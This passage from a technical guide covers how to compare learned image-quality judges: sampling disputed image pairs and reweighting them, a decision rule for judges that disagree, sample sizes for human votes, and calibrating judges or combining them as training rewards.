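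When testing learned judges, it is safer to choose existing images than to change pixels to move a score. Pixel changes tend to produce strange images that exploit a judge's weaknesses, and failures on those may not matter in ordinary use. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) uses existing images to test classifiers, searching a large unlabelled collection for images on which they disagree. It was inspired by Wang and Simoncelli's method and by the earlier *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* by Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, which compares many models using few human ratings.

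To settle a dispute about colour, a developer could make recoloured copies of a few thousand pictures, score them all with both judges, and show people about 100 pairs on which the judges strongly disagree. If people side with judge B on 80 of them, judge A is probably unreliable for this kind of edit.

Those votes don't estimate the average quality of the new images, because disputed pairs are unusual by design. Suppose the judges disagree strongly on 100 of 1,000 pairs. People prefer the new image in 30% of these and in 60% of the other 900. The correct overall figure is

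$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 57\%$$

A developer who surveyed only the disputed pairs would report 30% and get the direction of the effect wrong. The survey should therefore include a random sample of the remaining pairs and weight each group by its share of all pairs. The random sample also helps catch errors that disputed pairs can't reveal because both judges make them, such as a shared bias towards colourfulness.

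### A decision rule

Averaging the judges doesn't settle a dispute about direction, because the result depends on how many judges of each kind happen to be in the average. The following rule avoids this:

1. If either judge's paired-bootstrap interval includes zero, report both effects and intervals, but don't claim that the judges point in opposite directions.
2. If the intervals lie on opposite sides of zero and the judges measure different things, report the result by judge and state what each one measures.
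3. If the intervals lie on opposite sides of zero and the judges are meant to measure the same thing, report no direction until people have compared the images.
4. If a judge is related to the reward or the picker, get human ratings before claiming an improvement, even if all the judges agree.

Li and colleagues propose a more formal version of the third step for benchmarks that have some human labels. They calculate the distortion $D$, which is the judge's gap between two generators minus the gap in human judgements. If the interval for $D$ is larger than the error the comparison can tolerate, they recommend reporting the comparison as unresolved.

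The number of human votes depends on the smallest preference that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer the new images with probability $p$, using the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent votes is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

| People who prefer the new images | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |

Extra votes on the same pair add less information than votes on new pairs. If five people judge each pair and the correlation between their votes is 0.3, then 1,000 votes provide about as much information as 450 independent ones. But a study also needs enough different people, because tastes in contrast and colour vary.

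Votes on whether each image is correct need a different sample-size formula, because only prompts where the two images get different verdicts show which method is better. In Bhatnagar's first check, the verdicts differed on 96 of the 398 prompts. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point gap requires about 620 prompts, and 398 prompts gave a chance of about 60%. An earlier check in the same study used only 80 prompts, which gave a chance of about 17%. It found a gap of 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

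A developer who often compares similar changes can reuse the human labels to learn how far to trust each judge. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found with text judges that, after calibration on labelled pairs, using all the judges usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate ones. Even a judge right only 30% of the time is useful if its errors are consistent, because reversing its choices makes it right 70% of the time. The calibration has to use the same kind of images and edits, since a judge reliable for mild contrast changes may not be reliable for strong saturation.

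Disputed images need similar care when the scores serve as a training reward. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging the scores of two text judges produced a model that scored between the models trained on either judge alone. Averaging the scores and also dropping the roughly 5% most disputed answers produced a model that scored slightly above both.
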